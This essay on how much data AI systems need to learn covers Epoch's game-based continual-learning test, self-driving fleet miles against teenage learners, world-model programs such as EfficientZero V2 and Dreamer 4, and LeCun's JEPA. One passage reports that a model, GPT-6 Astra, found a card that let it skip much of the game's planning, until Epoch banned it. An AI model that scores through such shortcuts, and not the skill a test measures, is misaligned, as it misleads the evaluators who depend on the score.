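Epoch recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions at $30 an hour. Two dropped out early, leaving 13 in the results. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives. The players came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and some had played the game before, so they don't represent the general public. But they had the same number of playthroughs as the models, which makes this a more direct comparison of learning from experience than one based on pretraining data.

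At first the models showed little sign of learning, with scores that stayed roughly flat from one playthrough to the next and well below an expert's. After Astra's release in September, Epoch reported that leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. Because a model can score high by playing well from the start, Epoch also measured how much practice helped. It compared each model's result after ten playthroughs with its result in a separate run of only two, in which it had to do its best immediately.

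In July, giving models ten playthroughs instead of two produced a gain of about zero, and some models did worse with more practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch attributes the improvement to better note-taking. It can't compare these gains directly with human gains because people can't start again as beginners. For people, Epoch used the difference between their first two and last two playthroughs, which may overstate learning if they used the early ones to explore.

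Astra's first results also revealed a weakness in the test. The model had found a card that let it avoid much of the game's planning, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch considered the strategy legitimate but banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. Epoch's published score for Astra comes from a run without the card. When Epoch applied the ban to several other strong models, their scores hardly changed.

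Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch hired, reviewed an early version of the test in July. It called the game "extremely well constructed" but was less convinced by how the test measured continual learning. Models left contradictions and many irrelevant stories in their notes, and the auditors thought the set-up did too little to help the models. They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before the software condensed the conversation.

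Epoch declined both suggestions because it wanted to see whether models would manage their own notes without help. It accepts that a different design might bring out more learning. How the software handles memory can affect the score. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, or about two and a half objectives, when the software condensed its history at 250,000 tokens instead of letting it use nearly its whole context window. Four other models did slightly or considerably better at the lower limit, so a longer record doesn't always help. Epoch also tried giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but the extra practice had little effect and it dropped the longer runs to save money.

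## Learning to drive

Critics of scaling often use driving as their example. A teenager learns in 20 to 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 271 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's cars have covered 10 billion under human supervision. The gap is much smaller if the teenager's earlier life also counts as training. But nobody has built a program that could learn from comparable earlier experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. In the closest methods, a program learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to simulate practice, so it needs less real-world experience but more computation.

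### Practice hours and fleet miles

Patel, of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that a teenager practices for about 20 hours to learn to drive. A writer for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 20 to 50 hours is 600 to 1,500 miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is 180,000 to 450,000 times as far as the learner. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered gives a total for Tesla that is roughly 7 million to 17 million times the learner's. Both companies also train their software in simulation, where Waymo's has driven billions of miles.

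These totals measure how much the fleets have driven, not how much driving the software needed to learn. Waymo counts only the miles its cars drove after the company judged them ready to drive alone, and it leaves out test drives with a person at the wheel. Tesla may train on only a small part of its customers' driving.

The answer also depends on what counts as learning to drive. In an early experiment, the British company Wayve taught a real car to follow a lane in under 20 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Teaching a self driving car to follow a lane*. The car used reinforcement learning, and a safety driver took over when it made mistakes. Following a lane is a small part of driving, and the rest takes far longer to learn. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company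 Waymo will take to freeways*.

### Waymo's record

A newly licensed teenager is still a beginner, whereas Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average driver. Through June 2026, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo based the human figures on police reports, adjusted them for the parts of each city its cars use, and raised the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

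An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, had similar results. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

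Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes some critics' objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more for comparing how well people and networks learn than for judging pedestrian safety. Waymo's cars also have laser sensors and never get tired, which would help even a mediocre learner.

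The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble of 2026. It paused freeway rides in May after cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides nationwide (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

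Waymo then issued a second recall, of about 4,500 cars. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that eleven cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, three of them on 9 November, three days after Waymo had restricted its cars' driving to reduce this risk. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company had also recalled cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and that in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.

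People sometimes drive into closed lanes too, and without a count of how often, these incidents can't show that Waymo's cars are worse at this than people. They suggest that even a huge number of miles can leave a car unprepared for unusual situations. A teenager who has never driven past roadworks already knows what cones, workers and police cars are for. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

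### What driving can show about language models

Transformer points out that the systems that drive Waymo's cars are not LLMs. They learn from sensors and driving, so the ratio of miles doesn't directly measure how much text an LLM needs. But both are neural networks that developers train on very large numbers of examples, and driving is good evidence that this approach has needed a lot of data to produce a dependable physical skill. It is weaker evidence about AGI-like behaviour in office work, because a model could do most of that work well and still be unable to drive.

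### The teenager's sixteen years

The usual reply is that a teenager doesn't start from nothing. By 16 a person has spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to control a body. They have spent many of those hours as a passenger in a car. On this view, the first 16 years resemble pretraining and driving lessons resemble fine-tuning. The experiments with disguised video games support this reply, since people learned much more slowly when their earlier knowledge no longer helped.

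Patel answers that the gap is still at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold even after counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles take 333 million hours, about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, which fits that estimate. Waymo's 271 million miles take 9 million hours, about 100 times that waking life. Adding three billion simulated miles would raise Waymo's ratio to around 1,000. Most of a childhood has little to do with roads, so counting every waking hour understates the gap.

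Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's whole history. He instead imagines a general learning algorithm that, to match a person's childhood, spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. It then gets 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no algorithm known today would learn to drive as well as a person this way. He argues that if one existed, somebody would already have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

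This argument is better than the raw count of miles because both learners get similar experience. Its weak point is the claim that somebody would have tried, since an algorithm that works might need a network too large for a car or more computation than anyone could afford. Byrnes anticipates both possibilities and rejects them.

The author of the LessWrong essay thinks the size of the car's computer is a major factor. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the largest network that could fit is:

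16 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 4 bits = 32 billion parameters

That leaves no room for intermediate calculations or any other software. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain's 150 trillion synapses are about 4,700 times as many parameters as the car can hold. Developers typically run a leading LLM on about eight H200 chips, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, 70 times as much as the car. A company that can't enlarge the network has to compensate with more data, so the number of miles used for training may partly reflect a hardware limit.

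The memory limit probably explains some of the gap, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's challenge. A synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter, and a driver uses only part of the brain for driving. More importantly, the limit applies only to the network in the car. A developer could train a much larger one in a data centre and test it in a simulator, and Byrnes claims that no known algorithm would pass even then. A larger network may also still need too much data. In the formula for text, unlimited parameters reduced the data needed by a factor of about 77, compared with a small model trained on a great deal of data. If driving followed the same formula, which nobody has established, Waymo's 271 million miles would fall to 3.5 million.

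The essay's author accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's challenge but less than a fifth of the hours a 16-year-old has been awake. The program would start with no earlier experience, so if this untested guess is right, it would need less total experience than a teenager does.

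### Practising inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2 uses model-based reinforcement learning. In the ordinary, model-free kind, every lesson requires another real attempt. A model-based program also learns to predict what its actions will do, and it can then practise on the predictions:

1. The program acts for a while and records what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. It trains a network, the world model, to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and a chosen action.
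3. It starts from a recorded situation and runs the world model forward with different actions to find out where each one leads.
4. It adjusts its policy, the part that chooses actions, towards the choices with the best predicted results.
5. It acts in the real environment again and uses the new recordings to correct the world model.

To compare two simulated sequences of actions, the program adds up the predicted rewards and an estimate of what would come later. For a sequence of H steps, the total is:

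r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

Each *r* is the predicted reward at one step, and V(s_H) is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come after the sequence ends. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. EfficientZero V2 sets it to 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of an immediate one. V lets the program evaluate a sequence without simulating the whole game.

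A car could use this method to practise thousands of dangerous merges without risking a real one. But the practice is only as good as the world model. Each step is predicted from the one before, so small errors carry forward, and a long simulation can drift away from anything that would really happen. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) suggests that even the 15 steps simulated by an earlier program may be too many.

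According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo trains its software in a simulator derived from Google's Genie 3 world model, and Tesla has built one from its customers' video. Both companies still use an enormous amount of driving, so a lack of such simulated practice is not what holds back self-driving cars.

### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2 learned each of 26 Atari games from 100,000 moves, which takes about two hours at normal speed. It started with no knowledge of any game. Wang and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player:

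(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The average was 2.43 and the median 1.29, so the program learned to play the typical game better than the human after two hours. The average overstates its lead because a few very high scores pull it up. On this scale, the program scored about 14 times as well as the human in Breakout and about 12 times as well in Demon Attack, and those two games contribute 1.0 of the 2.43.

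The program did worse than the human on 11 of the 26 games. In Private Eye it scored 100 points while the human scored nearly 70,000, and in Freeway it scored nothing. Many of its failures came in games where a player must explore widely or act for a long time before earning any reward. A world model can't help much with rewards the program has never found, while a person can guess from experience that a key probably opens a door. The program did best at fast games that reward the player often.

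The program needed less real play because it reused its experience heavily. Before each Atari move, it ran 16 simulations to compare its options. It also used its latest world model to re-evaluate old moves. Under the published settings, it trained once per move on 256 stored examples, so it studied each of its 100,000 moves about 256 times on average. If repeated study counts as experience, as Byrnes thinks it should in comparisons with people, two hours of play amount to nearly 500 hours.

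Training takes little computation by the standards of LLMs. For a simulated walking task, a network with 1.3 million parameters took 2.7 hours per 100,000 training steps on a server with eight consumer graphics cards. At their rated 350 watts each, the cards would use about 7.6 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 20-watt brain uses in 16 days. This kind of program can learn some games with the same amount of real practice as people, but it uses far more energy.

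### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test, because a player must gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground before reaching a diamond. An experienced person takes about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Every copy succeeded within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Across the paper's experiments, larger versions performed better and needed less data.

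Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the next frames of video, then learned which actions the players had taken and which events counted as success on 20 tasks. Finally, it practised those tasks by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions.

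Hafner and colleagues then ran the program in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each, prompting it with one intermediate task after another. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. That is an achievement for a program that had never played the game before, but it is far worse than an experienced person, who finds a diamond in about 20 minutes.

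| Program | Data used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, imitation only | 2,500 hours of recordings, 270,000 hours of web video | Sticks in 53% of attempts |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | The same, plus 194,000 hours of live play | Diamonds and diamond tools |
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours of live play, with simplified crafting | Diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recordings | Diamonds in 0.7% of attempts |

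Dreamer 4 beat the imitation-only version of VPT with about a hundredth of the data. The programs also differ in design and controls, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. In a more informative comparison using the same recordings, Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images, to imitate the players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts and did better than a network trained from scratch, so general pretraining on text and pictures helped with a skill quite unlike writing. Starting from Dreamer 4's video predictor helped more, even before any simulated practice, although that predictor had been trained on Minecraft itself.

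Another experiment bears on how a driver might benefit from years in the passenger seat. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. The model still learned most of what it could about the effects of actions, getting 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy and the full benefit by another. A system could learn how the world moves mostly by watching, then use a small amount of hands-on experience to learn what its own controls do.

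### Saving experience in the physical world

Simulated practice takes a lot of computing. Hafner and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. On one H100, the finished world model produces 21 frames a second, about the speed of Minecraft itself, which an ordinary computer can run. For a game, then, simulated experience takes more computing than the real experience it replaces. Simulation makes more sense for a car or a robot, where real attempts are slow and a bad one can injure someone.

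It also explains why LLM developers have made little use of the method. A model learning to program can run its code to see whether it works, which usually takes fewer resources and is more accurate than predicting the result. The LessWrong essay predicts that learned world models will matter more where rewards are hard to check and real attempts are expensive.

Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects in a robot hand using vision. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, according to Patel, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not made robots dependable at complex, open-ended tasks. The same robot is therefore far more capable when a person controls it, which suggests that the hardware is not the main obstacle.

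Researchers have already used world models with physical robots. Wu and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of Dreamer to train robots in the real world, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 has let a robot move objects it had not seen before. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot video. People could then steer a simulated arm to pick up objects or flip over a bowl, and the predicted movements looked physically accurate. This tested the model's predictions, but it did not test whether a program that practised inside the model could control a real arm.

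## LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines should learn to predict how the world changes and use those predictions to plan. He objects to LLMs on several grounds and proposes an alternative design called JEPA. Most of his objections have weakened since he first made them, because LLMs can now learn from images and correct their own mistakes. In JEPA's best result so far, a robot arm can pick up unfamiliar objects after the system trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. But the system had first trained on over a million hours of other video, so it isn't data-efficient overall.

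LeCun uses "world model" to mean a predictor that estimates what would follow from an imagined action, like those the Atari and Minecraft programs used. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### Whether text is enough

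LeCun's best-known objection is that text carries too little information about the physical world. To support it, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data by eye than the largest LLM has from text. He repeated the comparison in Paris in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

Some evidence on this comes from V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun's group at Meta built without text. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) compared it with two networks trained on captioned pictures. They kept each network fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. On short clips in which the answer depends on how something moves, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, while the caption-trained networks scored 55.4% and 49.9%. On naming the object in a still photograph, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6%, slightly below the other two at about 88%.

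Networks therefore seem to learn more from captions about how things look than about how they move, though much of the difference probably comes from training on still pictures. InternVideo2, which was trained on video and text, scored 69.7% on the motion test, much closer to V-JEPA 2's score. The networks also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text.

These results support adding video to an LLM more than they support abandoning LLMs. Assran and colleagues connected their video network to a language model, and the combination answered 84.0% of questions correctly on a test of video understanding, the best result at the time for a system of about 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 also did better in Minecraft because it had first trained on text and pictures. LeCun's objection is strong against a model trained only on text, but leading models now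 train on images as well.

### Errors that compound

In lectures from 2023, LeCun argued that an LLM's mistakes must build up, because it writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing later brings it back. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability:

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no errors is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. If LLMs worked this way, they could never complete a long piece of reasoning, however much developers scaled them.

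The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often cluster, because an answer based on a misreading of the question has many wrong tokens, while one based on a correct reading may have none. Suppose each answer is 1,000 tokens long, and one in ten contains ten wrong tokens while the rest contain none. The average error rate is still 0.001, but 90% of the answers are right.

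The formula also treats every error as permanent. A model that reasons at length can test an intermediate result, find a contradiction and go back to fix it. If it repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001, and a 1,000-token answer is right 99% of the time.

Results from 2026 fit the reply better than LeCun's formula. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on unfamiliar games when it reasoned at length than when it didn't, although by LeCun's argument more tokens should have meant more mistakes. If each line of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and errors couldn't be corrected, the chance of a valid proof would be about 1 in 10^7,387. Lean checks every step, so errors can be fixed before later steps build on them.

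The argument is still somewhat persuasive for work that isn't checked along the way, such as a long business plan whose flaws appear only a year later. But world models have the same problem. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2's predictions get less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Their robot looks at the scene again after every action, much as a coding agent runs its program to see whether it works.

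LeCun limits the objection to what he calls a pure LLM. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he said that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, and that these are no longer pure LLMs. By that standard, much of his criticism applies to a kind of system that leading developers have moved beyond.

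He also told Manyika that developers have to train an LLM for every situation it may encounter. Experts can write answers to common questions, but there is no end to the uncommon ones, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic. The leading models' success on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games is evidence against the strong version of this claim, although practice on similar games may have helped.

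### Why video is harder to predict than text

A more technical objection concerns continuous, noisy data. An LLM such as K2 only has to list a probability for each of some 250,000 possible next tokens. A colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels, at 8 bits for each of three colours, has about 10^473,479 possible versions, and no network can list a probability for each of them.

Many details of the next frame also can't be predicted from the earlier ones. When a camera turns towards an unseen wall, nothing in the video shows which pictures hang there. A network that must predict every pixel has to invent such details or blur them. LeCun told Manyika that researchers had tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but that it "doesn't work that well".

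The number of possible images isn't enough to rule out models that generate them, though. There are also far too many possible long texts to list, and an LLM gets around this by predicting one token at a time. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time. They can produce one plausible picture without listing the probabilities of all the others. Video generators have also become good enough to serve as simulators for Dreamer 4 and, reportedly, for Waymo.

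A system can therefore learn about the world by generating video. LeCun's claim is more convincing as a claim about compute efficiency. A robot reaching for a cup needs to predict where the cup will be, but not the exact pattern of light on the table, so a system that predicts both does a lot of unnecessary computation.

### World models inside language models

LeCun's case would also be weaker if predicting tokens already caused a network to build a world model. Two experiments tested this in settings simple enough to check.

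In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The network was given only lists of moves, never the rules or a board. After training, the move it rated most likely to come next was illegal about once in 10,000 times. They then trained a second network to identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity, and the second network was wrong less than 2% of the time.

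The network might have stored this information without using it, so the researchers altered its internal activity to change the colour of one disc in its representation of the board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. Predicting tokens had produced a working model of a small world with fixed rules. But training took 20 million games, whereas a person can learn the rules in a few minutes, so a network can acquire a world model and still be very data-inefficient.

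Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York, and the networks almost always produced legal turns. But they often failed tests of whether they had learned a coherent map, in which routes that end at the same corner allow the same onward journeys and routes that end at different corners eventually allow different ones.

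The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. When 1% of the streets were closed and the networks had to find detours, their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network can therefore give good directions for ordinary trips without having an accurate map of the city.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello. A network trained on random games did well and one trained on tournament games did poorly, though both almost always chose legal moves. Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid, so it gives the network more information about the rules. The variety of the training data seems to matter a good deal, even with the same training method.

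These were small networks trained on one kind of data, so the results don't show how well a leading LLM understands a city. More recently, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on unfamiliar games and could use them to plan its moves. LeCun's claim that LLM agents can't predict the results of their actions is therefore too strong for worlds as simple as those games. But the New York study gives a reason to doubt that an LLM's model of a messier world is always coherent.

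### How JEPA works

LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared before and that his aim was to combine them. The central idea is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what will happen and leaves out the details.

Training uses pairs of related observations, *x* and *y*, such as the first and second halves of a video clip:

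1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns *x* into a list of numbers called a representation, s_x.
2. A second encoder turns *y* into its own representation, s_y.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. Where several outcomes are possible, it also takes an extra variable, *z*, that says which one occurred.
4. The training procedure measures the distance between the estimate and s_y, and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

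The distance is called the energy:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

LeCun uses the example of a video clip of a car approaching a fork in the road. The representation can keep the car's position, direction and speed, and leave out the trees beside the road. Leaving out the trees reduces the error, because the predictor can't foresee their details. The first half of the clip doesn't show which way the driver will turn, so the variable *z* represents the turn, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The system tries both values and keeps the one with the lower energy.

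The same freedom lets the system reach zero error without learning anything, a failure researchers call collapse. If both encoders turn every input into the same list of zeros, the predictor can also output zeros and will never be wrong, so the energy is zero for every pair. A model that predicts actual words or pixels can't fail this way, because the training data fixes the right answer.

One way to prevent collapse is to show the system mismatched pairs as well, such as the start of one video and the end of another, and train it to give these a high energy. LeCun expects this contrastive method to become impractical for rich data, since the number of mismatched examples it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to add requirements to the training objective:

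- s_x should contain as much information as possible about *x*.
- s_y should contain as much information as possible about *y*.
- s_y should be easy to predict from s_x.
- *z* should contain as little information as possible.

The first two requirements rule out the list of zeros. The last stops the predictor from ignoring *x* and copying the answer from *z*, which it could do if *z* were as long as s_y. Together, the requirements push the encoders to keep whatever is both informative and predictable.

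A trained predictor becomes useful for planning once it also takes an action as input. In LeCun's design, a separate cost module assigns a number to each predicted state, with lower numbers for better states. Part of the cost is fixed by the designer, like pain or hunger in an animal, and another part is a learned estimate of costs still to come. To choose what to do, the system looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

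C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t)

Here a_t is the action at step *t*. The system starts with a proposed sequence of actions, predicts where it leads, adds up the costs, and changes the actions to reduce the total. It carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result, and plans again. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 instead use their world models to train a policy, which can then choose actions quickly. LeCun's method needs no practice on a new task if someone can state the goal as a cost, but it needs more computation each time it acts.

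For longer plans, LeCun proposed stacking several JEPAs. The lower levels would predict fine detail over short periods, and the higher levels would predict broad outcomes further ahead. Similarly, a traveller plans a trip as a taxi ride and a flight, without working out each muscle movement.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the fullest test of these ideas so far. Assran and colleagues trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the rest. To prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a copy of the encoder that was not trained directly and changed more slowly than the original.

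LeCun rejects the idea that scaling LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence, but the network built on his approach also improved with scale, with diminishing returns similar to those of LLMs. Its average score on six tests of video and image recognition rose by 1 point when the number of training videos grew from 2 million to 22 million, and by another 1.5 points when the network grew from 300 million to a billion parameters. Longer training and sharper, longer clips brought the total gain to 4 points.

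V-JEPA 2 can also predict people's actions a short time ahead. In a test on cooking videos, it predicted the action that would begin one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged across types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

By then the network had been trained on video showing a great deal of movement, but it could not connect that movement with its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included failures, and no labels showed which attempts had succeeded. The predictor learned to estimate the representation of the next image from the current image, the arm's position and its next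 movement.

They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, giving it a photograph of the finished task as the goal. At each step, the system generated 800 possible movements, predicted the result of each, and measured how far that result was from the representation of the photograph. It then generated 800 more movements similar to the best ones, continued for ten rounds in all, and carried out the best movement.

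For comparison, they ran two other systems. Octo imitates human operators. It had already trained on over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the collection that V-JEPA 2's robot clips came from. Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, had trained on 20 million hours of video, and the team adapted it to predict the results of robot movements. The table shows success rates over ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

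| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

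With so few attempts, small differences could be luck, but the gap on placing a cup is too large for that. V-JEPA 2's robot training used 23,000 recordings, compared with Octo's million, so it was much more data-efficient at learning to control the arm. The tradeoff was more computation, since it took 16 seconds to choose each movement.

Cosmos took four minutes per movement on the same graphics card while considering only a tenth as many options. Evaluating one option took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2, a 150-fold difference. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting representations takes much less computation than predicting pixels, but it isn't a full test of video generators, because Cosmos had fewer options to choose from and V-JEPA 2's own developers had adapted Cosmos for the comparison.

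V-JEPA 2 was still slow, taking 16 seconds to plan each movement. Picking up and placing an object took 18 movements, so it needed nearly five minutes of planning for a task a person does in seconds. If the graphics card drew its rated 450 watts throughout, the planning used about 36 watt-hours, as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in almost two hours.

People also helped the robot pick and place objects by giving it two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched between goals after a set number of steps. The higher levels of LeCun's design would have to work out such intermediate goals without help. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. They describe planning over longer periods as an unsolved problem, because prediction errors grow and the number of possible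 action sequences rises exponentially.

### How much data a world model needs

V-JEPA 2 learned in roughly the order that Byrnes described in his driving challenge, with long general experience followed by brief instruction. Its million hours of video are about 11 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, and over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has. Both ratios are far below the ratio of about 100,000 between an LLM's text and a child's. But V-JEPA 2 still learned far less than a four-year-old, who can pick up almost any cup at the first attempt, as well as talk, run and draw.

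Training used little energy by the standards of leading LLMs. Based on figures from Assran and colleagues, pretraining the largest version took the equivalent of one Nvidia A100 chip running for about seven years. At 400 watts, that is 25 megawatt-hours, or seven times what a brain uses in 20 years. The chips that trained Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much. Researchers can therefore still test JEPA without using much energy, but the two systems' abilities are too different for this comparison to show that JEPA is the more energy-efficient way to learn.

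Some advocates of world models want to combine LeCun's method, JEPA, with video generation. In November 2026, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released a system that predicts changes in an internal representation and turns the result into video. People can then compare the prediction with what happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). A pure JEPA doesn't allow this comparison because it can't turn its representations back into images.

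### LeJEPA and the work of 2026

By 2025 researchers were preventing collapse with tricks, including the slow copy in V-JEPA 2, that needed careful tuning and that nobody fully understood. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced them with a single rule. They proved that if nobody knows what tasks a network will later face, its representations should form an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is equally wide in every direction and densest in the middle. If the cloud is stretched, some features become easy to use and others hard.

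The rule also prevents collapse, since a cloud shrunk to one point has no width. To enforce it, the training procedure measures the cloud's spread along many random directions and applies a penalty wherever the spread doesn't match a bell curve. This takes about 50 lines of code and has one setting to adjust. A network trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, with only a simple classifier on top.

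Balestriero and LeCun trained networks only on pictures of galaxies and compared them with DINOv2 and DINOv3, image models trained on very large collections of ordinary photographs. The galaxy-trained networks classified galaxies better, even with a single labelled example of each type. For a narrow task, a small amount of relevant data can therefore be more useful than a huge amount of general data. This kind of data efficiency helps less with general intelligence, which requires a system to cope with tasks that nobody chose in advance.

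In May 2026 David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved a stronger result, described in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). Under strict conditions, LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, rather than just a convenient pattern in the pixels. Plans made with the learned representation would then be as good as plans made with the variables themselves. For this to hold, the hidden variables must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the training data must cover the possible situations evenly.

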